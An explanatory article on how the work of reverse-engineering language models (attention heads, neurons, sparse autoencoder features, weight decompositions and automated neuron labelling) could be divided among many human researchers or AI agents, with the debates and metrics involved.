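# Dividing the work of reverse-engineering large language models among many researchers or AI agents

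## What reverse-engineering a language model involves, and the proposal to divide it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Most of the work today concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text and predict what comes next. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

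Researchers speak of reverse engineering a language model because they compare the task to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the semi-formal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. Many researchers aim for less. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks complete understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which seeks enough understanding to help with a particular safety task. Dividing the work among many people, or more recently many AI agents, makes most sense for ambitious interpretability, where the amount of work is a problem.

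### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, the list is 768 numbers long. It then passes through a stack of layers (12 in that model), and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*:

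$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the list for one token after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and $f^{l}$ is the contribution of its neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the token itself and every earlier token, then adds a mixture of information from them, weighted by the scores. A neuron works on one token at a time. It measures how strongly the token's current list points in one direction, then adds an amount of another direction that depends on the result. The neurons in a layer together form its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Heads, neurons and MLP layers are all *components*, which are parts that the architecture supplies and anyone can count.

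The running total $h$ is called the *residual stream*. Researchers say that components "read from" it and "write to" it, meaning only the multiplications and additions just described. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component has its own frequencies. A head in layer 1 can pass information directly to a head in layer 5 if it writes to directions that align with those the later head reads from. So explaining a head may require knowing about components many layers away.

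A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers treat as standing for one concept. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a model's activity when it processes the token "dog" may contain features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Bereska and Gavves note that if every neuron held exactly one feature, researchers could understand a network by describing all its neurons and their connections. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. A network with $n$ neurons has only $n$ perfectly perpendicular directions in which to store concepts, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes some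 interference, which a network can tolerate as long as few of the concepts are active at once. To separate the overlapping concepts, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that represents the model's activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers disagree about whether these learned features are the right units.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components or features that together carry out one behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model predicts "urs". This prediction requires two heads. A "previous token head" records in the residual stream, at the position of "urs", that the token before it was "D". When the text reaches "D" again, an "induction head" reads that record and raises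 the probability of "urs". A researcher who looked only at the induction head would have trouble saying where its information came from.

Two kinds of experiment test such claims. The first, *ablation*, removes a component's contribution to see what changes in the output. When Wang ablated a closely connected group of heads that included five induction heads, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy from earlier in the text. But when researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, removed a circuit that they had identified as mainly responsible for one behaviour, the model's performance suffered surprisingly little, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, 2022). Because of this *self-repair*, a small effect from ablation doesn't show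 that a component is unimportant.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. A researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves one component's activity, and then substitutes it while running the model on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about which country the question concerns. The experiment can't detect information that both prompts share, such as that the answer has to be a city.

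### The stages of the work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities and smaller laboratories, describes a fairly standard process for reverse-engineering a network. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and then validate the descriptions. If a description fails its test, they revise either the description or the decomposition. Connecting the parts into circuits is part of the description step in this scheme, but it takes enough work to count as a separate stage.

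Describing a unit means saying what makes it active, what follows when it is active, or preferably both. The simplest method is to collect the pieces of text that activate the unit most strongly and look for what they share, but this can easily mislead researchers. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in a language model's activity, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Even for arbitrary directions, the examples often share a plausible-looking theme. A description at this stage is therefore a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues criticize researchers in the field for commonly treating such hypotheses as conclusions.

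For circuits, the review sets out a more detailed procedure:

1. Choose a task that the model can do, and a dataset of examples.
2. Treat the model as a graph, usually with attention heads and MLP layers as its nodes, though some recent work uses SAE features.
3. Use patching or a faster approximation to find the nodes and connections that matter for the task.
4. Work out what each of those does, by guessing, designing an experiment, and guessing again.
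5. Test the whole circuit for faithfulness (does it closely match the full model's behaviour?), minimality (does it contain anything unnecessary?) and completeness (does it leave anything important out?).

Software now does much of step 3, and language models can write short descriptions of single neurons or features from the examples that activate them most strongly. For step 4, Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers relying on intuition and custom experiments, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) still describes explaining a located circuit as labour-intensive and hard to standardise. Extra workers would be most useful at step 4, but it is also the step for which instructions are hardest to write.

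### The "interpretability mine"

The proposal to hire a large group for this work grew out of a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *How might a herd of interns help with AI or biosecurity*, someone asked whether AI or biosecurity had tasks for a large group of lightly supervised interns. The questioner had worked at an institute where 60 or 70 interns collected and coded data for terrorism research, and had been impressed by what such a group could produce. In *Answer to 'How might a herd of interns help with AI'*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) described an "interpretability mine", a plan he had considered as head of Redwood's interpretability research. Redwood would take on 50 interns, give them a three-week course on transformers and its own tools, and have them spend the rest of the internship building mechanistic explanations of parts of a model like GPT-2.

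He often joked that the 50 interns could get through every attention head in GPT-2 in about 11 and a half days. The model has 48 layers with 12 heads each, or 576 heads in total, and each intern would spend a full day on one head before moving to the next.

The calculation mistakenly combines figures from two models. According to the model list in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), the basic GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) confirms the total of 1,200 heads for GPT-2 XL. The interns would therefore need just under three days for the small model and 24 days for the large one. Llama 3 70B, a much bigger model from Meta with 80 layers of 64 heads, would take them about 102 days. Spending a day on each head, as Shlegeris joked, would still be practical even for models far larger than the one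 he had in mind.

But heads are only part of a model, and there are far more connections between heads than heads. In GPT-2 XL, any head can in principle feed any head in a later layer, which gives 705,000 pairs (1,128 pairs of layers, times 25 × 25). Checking them all at one pair per intern per day would take more than 38 years. Wang has a program that scores every such connection, including those involving neurons, in a model of 6.9 billion parameters in 11 minutes. The interns could use the scores to choose which pairs to examine first. However, the program uses only the weights, so it shows which connections are possible, not which ones the model uses on real text.

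Shlegeris didn't think that the number of interns was what stood in the way. He named three bottlenecks:

- a good working definition of what it means to interpret an attention head, together with some way to check the quality of the interns' explanations;
- an organisational structure that would make the arrangement work;
- tools that would make the job relatively easy for a bright computer science or maths undergraduate fresh from the three-week course.

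He gave a 30% chance that by July he would wish he had the 50 interns, which he thought was too low to justify organising anything. When asked afterwards, he said he was glad not to have had them, though he now gave a 75% chance that an event with at least 25 participants would happen by the end of the following January. Redwood announced a programme for 30 to 50 people that October.

Money and effort can plausibly provide the tools and the organisation. The missing definition is a harder problem because hiring makes it worse. Without an agreed test for a finished explanation, 50 interns produce 50 sets of notes a day, and someone senior has to judge each one. When Nadeau and colleagues announced the Redwood programme, they said the lack of a clear standard of evidence had been a big obstacle to spreading their own research over many people, since they expected the results to be pretty unreliable.

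### Four ways to divide the work

Shlegeris's plan assigns heads, but a head is only one possible *work unit*, the piece of the model or task given to one *worker* (a human researcher or an AI agent). There are at least four ways to divide the work, each based on a different assumption about the model.

**By component or feature.** Each worker takes an attention head, a neuron or an SAE feature and describes what it does. The result would resemble a table in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which lists possible roles for notable heads in every layer of GPT-2 small. In the first layer, one head's top six features are all variants of the word "of", and another head seems to track long-range context such as headlines. A great advantage of this division is that one can count the units in advance and know when all of them have been examined. It assumes that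 each unit has a job someone can state without knowing much about the rest of the model, which looks reasonable for the "of" head but doubtful for an induction head. Sharkey and colleagues also report that attention heads, like neurons, are often polysemantic, so a worker may need to find several jobs for one unit and may stop after the first.

In a division **by behaviour**, a worker or a small team takes something the model does and looks for the circuit behind it. Redwood's stock example is the sentence "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Bob". The worker can follow the connections wherever they lead, which avoids the trouble with the induction head. This division assumes that the model's behaviour comes in separable pieces, that each piece depends on a manageable set of parts, and that human names for tasks correspond to those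 pieces. There is some evidence against these assumptions. One group of closely connected heads that Wang found contained the five induction heads and two of the three heads that write the name in the Bob and Alice task, so two teams working on these two behaviours would be studying nearly the same part of the model. Sharkey and colleagues add that a circuit can match the model well on average over a task's examples but poorly on individual ones. Nobody has a list of all the behaviours of a language model, so there is no way to calculate when the work would be done, as Shlegeris's sum does. Rai and colleagues observe that if circuits also differ from model to model, each new model and task would take a lot of separate effort.

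The work can be divided **by stage**, with one worker finding the units, another explaining them, and perhaps a third testing the explanations. Designers of *interpretability agents*, language models that use tools to choose and run their own experiments on another model, have adopted this arrangement. *InterpAgent*, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), has a supervisor, one sub-agent that searches for features and another that explains them. The agent that Khan and colleagues built starts from a circuit that has already been located and examines it one component at a time, so it combines division by stage with division by component. Division by stage assumes that the output of each stage is good enough to pass on. In the cycle that Sharkey and colleagues describe, however, a failed test can send the work all the way back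 to the choice of units, which means that the later workers were explaining the wrong units. Division by stage also saves little time on a single unit, since the explainer has to wait for the finder. It is more useful when there are many units to work through.

One way to divide the work is by **repeated independent attempts**, in which several workers get the same whole question and someone compares their answers. This method assumes the least about the model, which doesn't have to be separable into parts. It does assume that there is one correct account that sound attempts will approach, and that the workers won't all make the same mistake. Experience so far is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues point to cases in which different approaches to the same phenomenon produced different interpretations. Such disagreement is useful because it indicates that some of the accounts are wrong or incomplete.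 Agreement is harder to interpret when the workers are AI agents. Khan and colleagues warn that on well-known circuits an agent may recall the published answer instead of deriving it from experiments. If several agents recall the same paper, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the paper's own.

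## Choosing the units by which to divide a model

Every way of dividing the work depends at some point on a list of parts. Even a team that studies one behaviour has to say which parts of the model produce it. For a large group of workers, a good list would meet four requirements:

- Coverage: the units together account for what the model computes, so that nothing important is left once workers have explained them all.
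- Agreement: two workers who drew up the list separately would get the same one. Otherwise they can't combine their notes or check each other's.
- Independence: a worker can understand one unit mostly without understanding the others.
- Testability: an explanation of a unit makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

No unit that researchers have tried meets all four.

### The parts that come with the model

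Attention heads do very well on agreement, since all researchers would count the same 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. They do badly on independence, because an induction head relies on the output of a previous token head. Researchers can test claims about a head by ablating it, but the results can mislead because self-repair can hide the ablation's effect. A list of heads also leaves out most of the model's parts, since GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, or 256 for every head. Heads and neurons together come close to full coverage, because a layer adds only their outputs to the residual stream.

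Researchers can agree on what counts as a neuron, as they can with heads, and neurons are much smaller. But in real networks a neuron often fires for more than one feature, so its job is not necessarily simpler. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Its superposition hypothesis is meant to explain why real networks often differ.

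Evidence from language models also seemed to count against using neurons as units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a small one-layer transformer, then scored the SAE's features and the model's neurons on a rubric for interpretability. They considered features that scored above 8 quite interpretable, and the median neuron scored 0. After results like this, many researchers stopped treating neurons as units and worked with learned features instead.

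### How an SAE produces its list

An SAE works on the model's activity at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Let $x$ be the list of numbers there for one token. The SAE converts it into a longer list $f$, with one number for each feature in the dictionary, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be completely inactive. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that stands for one feature, and these columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ over a large collection of text to minimise

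$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers also fix the length of the columns, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the second term by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token.

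The formula doesn't refer to meaning, but researchers hope that the sparsest way of rebuilding the activity will use the same concepts as the model. The researcher still has to choose the size of the dictionary and the random numbers from which training starts. The model doesn't determine either choice, and both change the list.

Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same concept differently. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for terriers, sheepdogs and cartoon dogs. The separate features give a more accurate reconstruction because each can have a slightly different direction. This may not be a serious problem. Bricken and colleagues discuss the possibility that a dictionary of the wrong size still shows the true features, only at a coarser or finer resolution. In that case, two teams using dictionaries of different sizes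 would be studying the same features at different levels of detail.

A larger dictionary may also merge concepts that were separate, because doing so can lower the penalty. Suppose that "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that an input contains both at strength 1. With a separate feature for each, the penalty is $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$. A single "red triangle" feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same input perfectly with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. So if red triangles are common in the training text and the dictionary has a spare entry, training favours the merged feature, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Because the larger dictionary can merge concepts and also pick up things that the smaller one missed, neither is generally just a more detailed version of the other.

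Many different dictionaries do almost equally well on the formula, and which one training reaches depends on the starting numbers, which are set by a random seed. The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a fair comparison first matches up features that point in nearly the same direction. Even after matching, dictionaries trained on the same activity with different seeds share only some of their features. The unmatched features may still be meaningful, and a worker could write a sensible description of each without suspecting that a second run would have left it out.

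A project can avoid the practical difficulty by publishing one dictionary and requiring everyone to use it. That makes the workers' notes compatible, but it doesn't make the dictionary correct, and there is no settled method for producing a good one. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of notes from Stanford on a rap verse that mocks SAEs, explains the complaint that training them is more art than science. It also cites a result from the AxBench benchmark, on which SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

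SAEs also have trouble with coverage. Their reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder $x - \hat{x}$ belongs to no feature, so no worker receives it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption behind using ever larger dictionaries to shrink the remainder, which is that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The essay also raises the possibility that a model's computation breaks down into basic variables, many of which match no concept people would find interpretable. A complete catalogue could then contain many entries that no worker could describe.

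### Features from a model that has learned nothing

Researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These transformers have learned no concepts, yet the resulting features can score about as well on commonly used aggregate metrics as features from a trained model.

A random network still receives real text and turns each token into its own list of numbers. The word "of" therefore produces a recognisable pattern in the first layer, even if the layer does nothing useful with it. An SAE can find that pattern, and a worker can label it "the word 'of'" and correctly predict when it will appear. The more complex cases may arise because the text already contains many overlapping concepts, which random layers largely preserve, or because the random layers create some of the overlap themselves.

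Some SAE features from trained models clearly come from learned computation, and the experiment doesn't show that all of them are artefacts. But the usual scores can't pick out the learned ones, which is a failure of testability. A description that predicts when a feature is active may only show that the worker has noticed something about the text. To find out whether the model uses the feature, the worker has to change the feature and look at the output.

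It also suggests an easy control for a large project. The organisers could mix some features from an untrained copy of the model into each worker's assignment without identifying them. If the workers' explanations of those features score as well as their explanations of features from the trained model, the scoring needs work.

### Dividing the weights

SAE features describe a model's activity, which is what it computes on a particular text. *Parameter decomposition* instead divides the model's weights, the numbers it computes with. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026.

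The approach rewrites each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how strongly its input points in the direction $v_c$, then adds that much of the direction $u_c$ to the output. A matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways. Training is meant to find one in which the model needs only a few pieces on any token. To check this, the procedure partly or wholly removes the pieces it predicts are unnecessary for a token, and penalises any change in the model's output.

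This gives parameter decomposition an advantage on two of the requirements. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, which leaves little room for an unexplained remainder. Each piece also comes with a claim about when the model needs it, which another worker can test by removing the piece. Agreement is more doubtful because the procedure, like SAE training, starts from random numbers and uses however many pieces the researcher allows. The same worries therefore apply until someone shows that different runs find the same pieces. A single mechanism may also involve pieces of several matrices, which somebody would have to group before assigning them to a worker.

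### The case for going back to neurons

The case for both learned units rests on the belief that neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this. He had helped to establish that belief himself. He co-wrote the 2020 work that presented the best-known polysemantic neuron, which is in the image model InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

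He now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples are better evidence than the V shape alone, because a neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. The new description also correctly excludes the dobermann's face, even though it is an animal face.

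Cammarata calls his general explanation *recursive generalisation*. A neuron starts with one job and gains related ones during training, which can lead to further jobs in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well take it for a random mixture. Under superposition, by contrast, we would expect a neuron's jobs to be unrelated, because unrelated concepts rarely occur together and so rarely interfere.

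He blames much of the remaining mess on old architectures. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable when his group first studied it. He reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after later improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data.

For language models, the essay counts *poles* instead of neurons. A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can have. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream at its positive pole and subtracts it at its negative pole. Different texts can activate the two poles, so a worker has two things to explain for each neuron. The blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba: roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related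 jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

Much of the excitement came from a comparison with GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata, while at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but the two figures come from different tests. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of 307,200 neurons, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* records that 5,203 of these explanations (1.7%) captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activity. Finding "one main meaning" is an easier standard. The "diy" neuron might meet it, but a short description of its main job could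 miss enough of its offshoots to fail the 2023 test. The models that write the explanations have also improved much since GPT-4. To find out how much of the gain comes from each change, someone would have to score today's explanations by the 2023 method. Comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen is worse still, because it also changes the model and counts poles instead of neurons, and thezvi warns readers against treating it as a like-for-like jump.

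### The technical paper and a test on more models

Curt Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's released the essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November 2026. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), its three arguments are that only a small share of neurons matters on any one token, that automatically written descriptions can predict how neurons behave, and that most neurons have a single "computational function". A computational function is a set of contexts in which the neuron fires, together with the reason it fires in them.

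The numbers for the first argument come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the others to zero. They did not change the one expert that every token uses. The loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

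That test covered only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed it and ran it on 23, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring what share of its neurons each model has to keep. The 17 dense models, in which every token passes through all the neurons, needed far more than 7.8%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token.

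The number of neurons matters more than the share for dividing the work. Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model requires considering twenty times as many neurons as for the smallest, even if every neuron has a clear role. Both tests rank neurons by strength, but they don't measure what the strong ones do or whether their roles are clear.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but thought it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

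A loose definition could inflate the count. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, insulin and other things, all made in Italy. The example illustrates Cammarata's point, but it also shows how a clever worker could find a theme for almost any list. A theme is useful only if it predicts new cases. An "Italy" neuron, for example, should fire for Italian kiwifruit but not for kiwifruit from New Zealand.

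Some of Cammarata's examples pass a test of this kind. He found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in an encoding called Base64, and he thought he had finally found one that responded to an arbitrary mixture. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr", though he could easily have found something else.

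Cammarata and Nanda seem to disagree about the harder cases partly because they differ on how to count a neuron's meanings. Cammarata says that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the meanings are similar from the network's point of view. He adds that calling a neuron polysemantic is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron, since it means only that nobody has a good explanation yet. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

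Cammarata's argument is reasonable as an account of how networks learn, but it can't make the definition strict. If any failure to find a theme can be the observer's fault, it is hard to say what would count as a polysemantic neuron. The technical paper's "computational functions" are better because people can count them. Either way, an organiser should count meanings as well as neurons, because a worker has to find and test each meaning, even if a group of them may be a single unit for the network.

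Nanda's other objection would apply even with a strict definition. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers could work out part of what a neuron does without being sure they had found all of it. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

If a worker looks at 1,000 random cases in which a neuron is active and all of them fit the description, the neuron could still be doing a second, undiscovered job in up to about 0.3% of cases (at 95% confidence). If the neuron is active on one token in a hundred, that is as many as 30,000 times in a billion tokens. The sample also represents only the kind of text it was drawn from. testingthewaters recalls that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data, so a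 description checked only on ordinary text hasn't been tested where it matters most.

This objection applies equally to heads and SAE features. Some of the essay's admirers concluded from it that interpretability is nearly finished, and the objection weakens that claim much more than it weakens the case for neurons as units. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and he labels as highly speculative the idea that a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need.

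### Handing out the work

Of the units discussed here, neurons are the easiest to assign. Nobody has to train anything first, and the numbering is permanent, so a note about neuron 3,000 in layer 20 will mean the same thing to every later researcher or agent. But there are a lot of neurons. At a day per neuron, Shlegeris's 50 interns would need almost 17 years for GPT-2 XL. If an AI agent could do a neuron in ten minutes, a thousand copies of it would finish in a little over two days. Dividing a model by neurons therefore more or less requires AI agents, and Cammarata envisages running experiments "at agentic scale".

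Neurons are still hard to study independently of one another. Cammarata now thinks of a neuron less as a detector than as a gate that lets some information through and blocks other information. If he is right, a worker needs to know what information reaches the neuron and where it goes next. He also expects each explanation to constrain the explanations of connected neurons, so the work should get easier as more neurons are explained. For both reasons, it would be better to give each worker a group of closely connected neurons than a random selection, along with any existing notes on the groups that feed into it. Mistakes in the early notes, however, will spread to the explanations that rely on them.

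The organiser can assign each attention head to one person for several days. A model has few enough heads to make this practical, and each head probably does several things that a quick look would miss. Starting with the early layers makes sense, so that whoever studies the induction head can read about the previous token head first.

SAE features require more central control. One team has to choose a dictionary size, train the dictionary and freeze it before anyone else can begin, and a better dictionary a year later would make many of the old notes useless. Because the features depend on the seed, the organiser can check conclusions by giving a second group a dictionary trained with a different seed. If both groups reach the same conclusion about the model, it probably doesn't depend on an accident of the dictionary's training. This doubles the work, so it is best kept for conclusions that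 people intend to rely on.

Pieces of the weights would have to be prepared centrally, as SAE features are, but a worker's answers would be easier to check because the decomposition includes a claim about when each piece matters. For now, they suit a small team, which could decompose one model twice from different starting points and see how many of the same pieces appear both times.

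## Describing millions of units in parallel

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write most descriptions of neurons and features. The result is usually a *label*, which is a description of a few words or a sentence, and a score that estimates how well the label fits.

### From examples to a scored label

The procedure is much the same for an SAE feature, a neuron or one of a neuron's poles:

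1. Run the model on a large amount of text, record the unit's activity on every token, and keep the passages in which it is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the *explainer*, with the active words marked, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the *simulator*, along with passages that the explainer has not seen. The simulator predicts the unit's activity on each token.
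4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

The dataset in *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* contains the results of step 1 for a whole model, with 32 passages for each of 458,752 neurons, or more than 14 million passages in total. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives an example of step 2 in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most people would guess that the feature responds to idioms.

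The standard score for step 4 is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activity on token $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted activity, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activity, and 0 means they don't follow it at all.

EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that description A says exactly this and description B says only "the word 'stop'". With invented numbers for one short passage, the simulator might produce:

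| | Don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The formula gives $42/\sqrt{66 \times 30} \approx 0.94$ for A and $30/\sqrt{66 \times 48} \approx 0.53$ for B. Predicting 6 where the real value was 9 doesn't lower A's score, because correlation ignores overall scale. A scores below 1 only because it missed the weak activity on "at".

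If the passage had ended at "bus", A and B would have scored the same, so the choice of test passages matters a lot. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the 20 passages with the highest activity in a fresh sample of text, plus five random ones to penalise descriptions that are too broad. But most random passages don't contain the word "stop", so B would often not be penalised.

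### Why no unit has to wait for another

To label neuron 3,000 in layer 20, a worker needs some text and a record of that neuron's activity on it, but not the labels of other neurons. This means workers can label neurons in any order, and if a worker fails on one, someone can redo it without redoing the rest.

Only step 1 involves all the units together, since a single run of the model can record every unit's activity. This step is also easy to divide, because each machine can process a share of the text and keep its own top 32 passages for every unit. The overall top 32 must be in those lists, so merging them is simple.

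Describing features in parallel speeds up the work almost in proportion to the number of workers. EleutherAI found that a compressed version of Llama 3 70B took about 3.1 seconds to write one description on a single graphics card. At that rate, one card would take about 36 days to describe a million features, and 36 cards would take about one day.

The advice to study connected neurons together doesn't apply here, because the pipeline asks only which text makes a unit active.

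Workers who work separately also tend to describe the same thing differently. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels, has two automatically generated labels for one feature of Qwen3-32B. A Gemini model wrote "tech product and industry news", while GPT-5 mini's label describes headings and section titles. Both could be partly right if the feature fires on technology headlines, but a search for "headings" would find only the second label.

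One remedy is to restrict the language workers may use. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with structured descriptions, modelled on the patterns programmers use to search documents. These were as accurate as ordinary descriptions, but shorter and more consistent. For a project with thousands of workers, the consistency is probably worth some loss of expressiveness.

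### From 307,200 neurons to millions of features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used this pipeline to explain GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring. The Decoder quotes a typical label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

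Most of the explanations were bad. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI said that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

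*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter test to these labels, treating each as a claim that the neuron fires on all text about a concept and on no other text. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and they had little or no value for predicting what would happen when researchers intervened on the neuron.

By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs with far more features than GPT-2 XL has neurons, and simulation was too expensive to use on them. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2. It put the cost of its own pipeline at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic.

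Most of the saving came from replacing token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a language model uses a label to predict which of several passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it uses the label to predict whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a label that names the right words but leaves out their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

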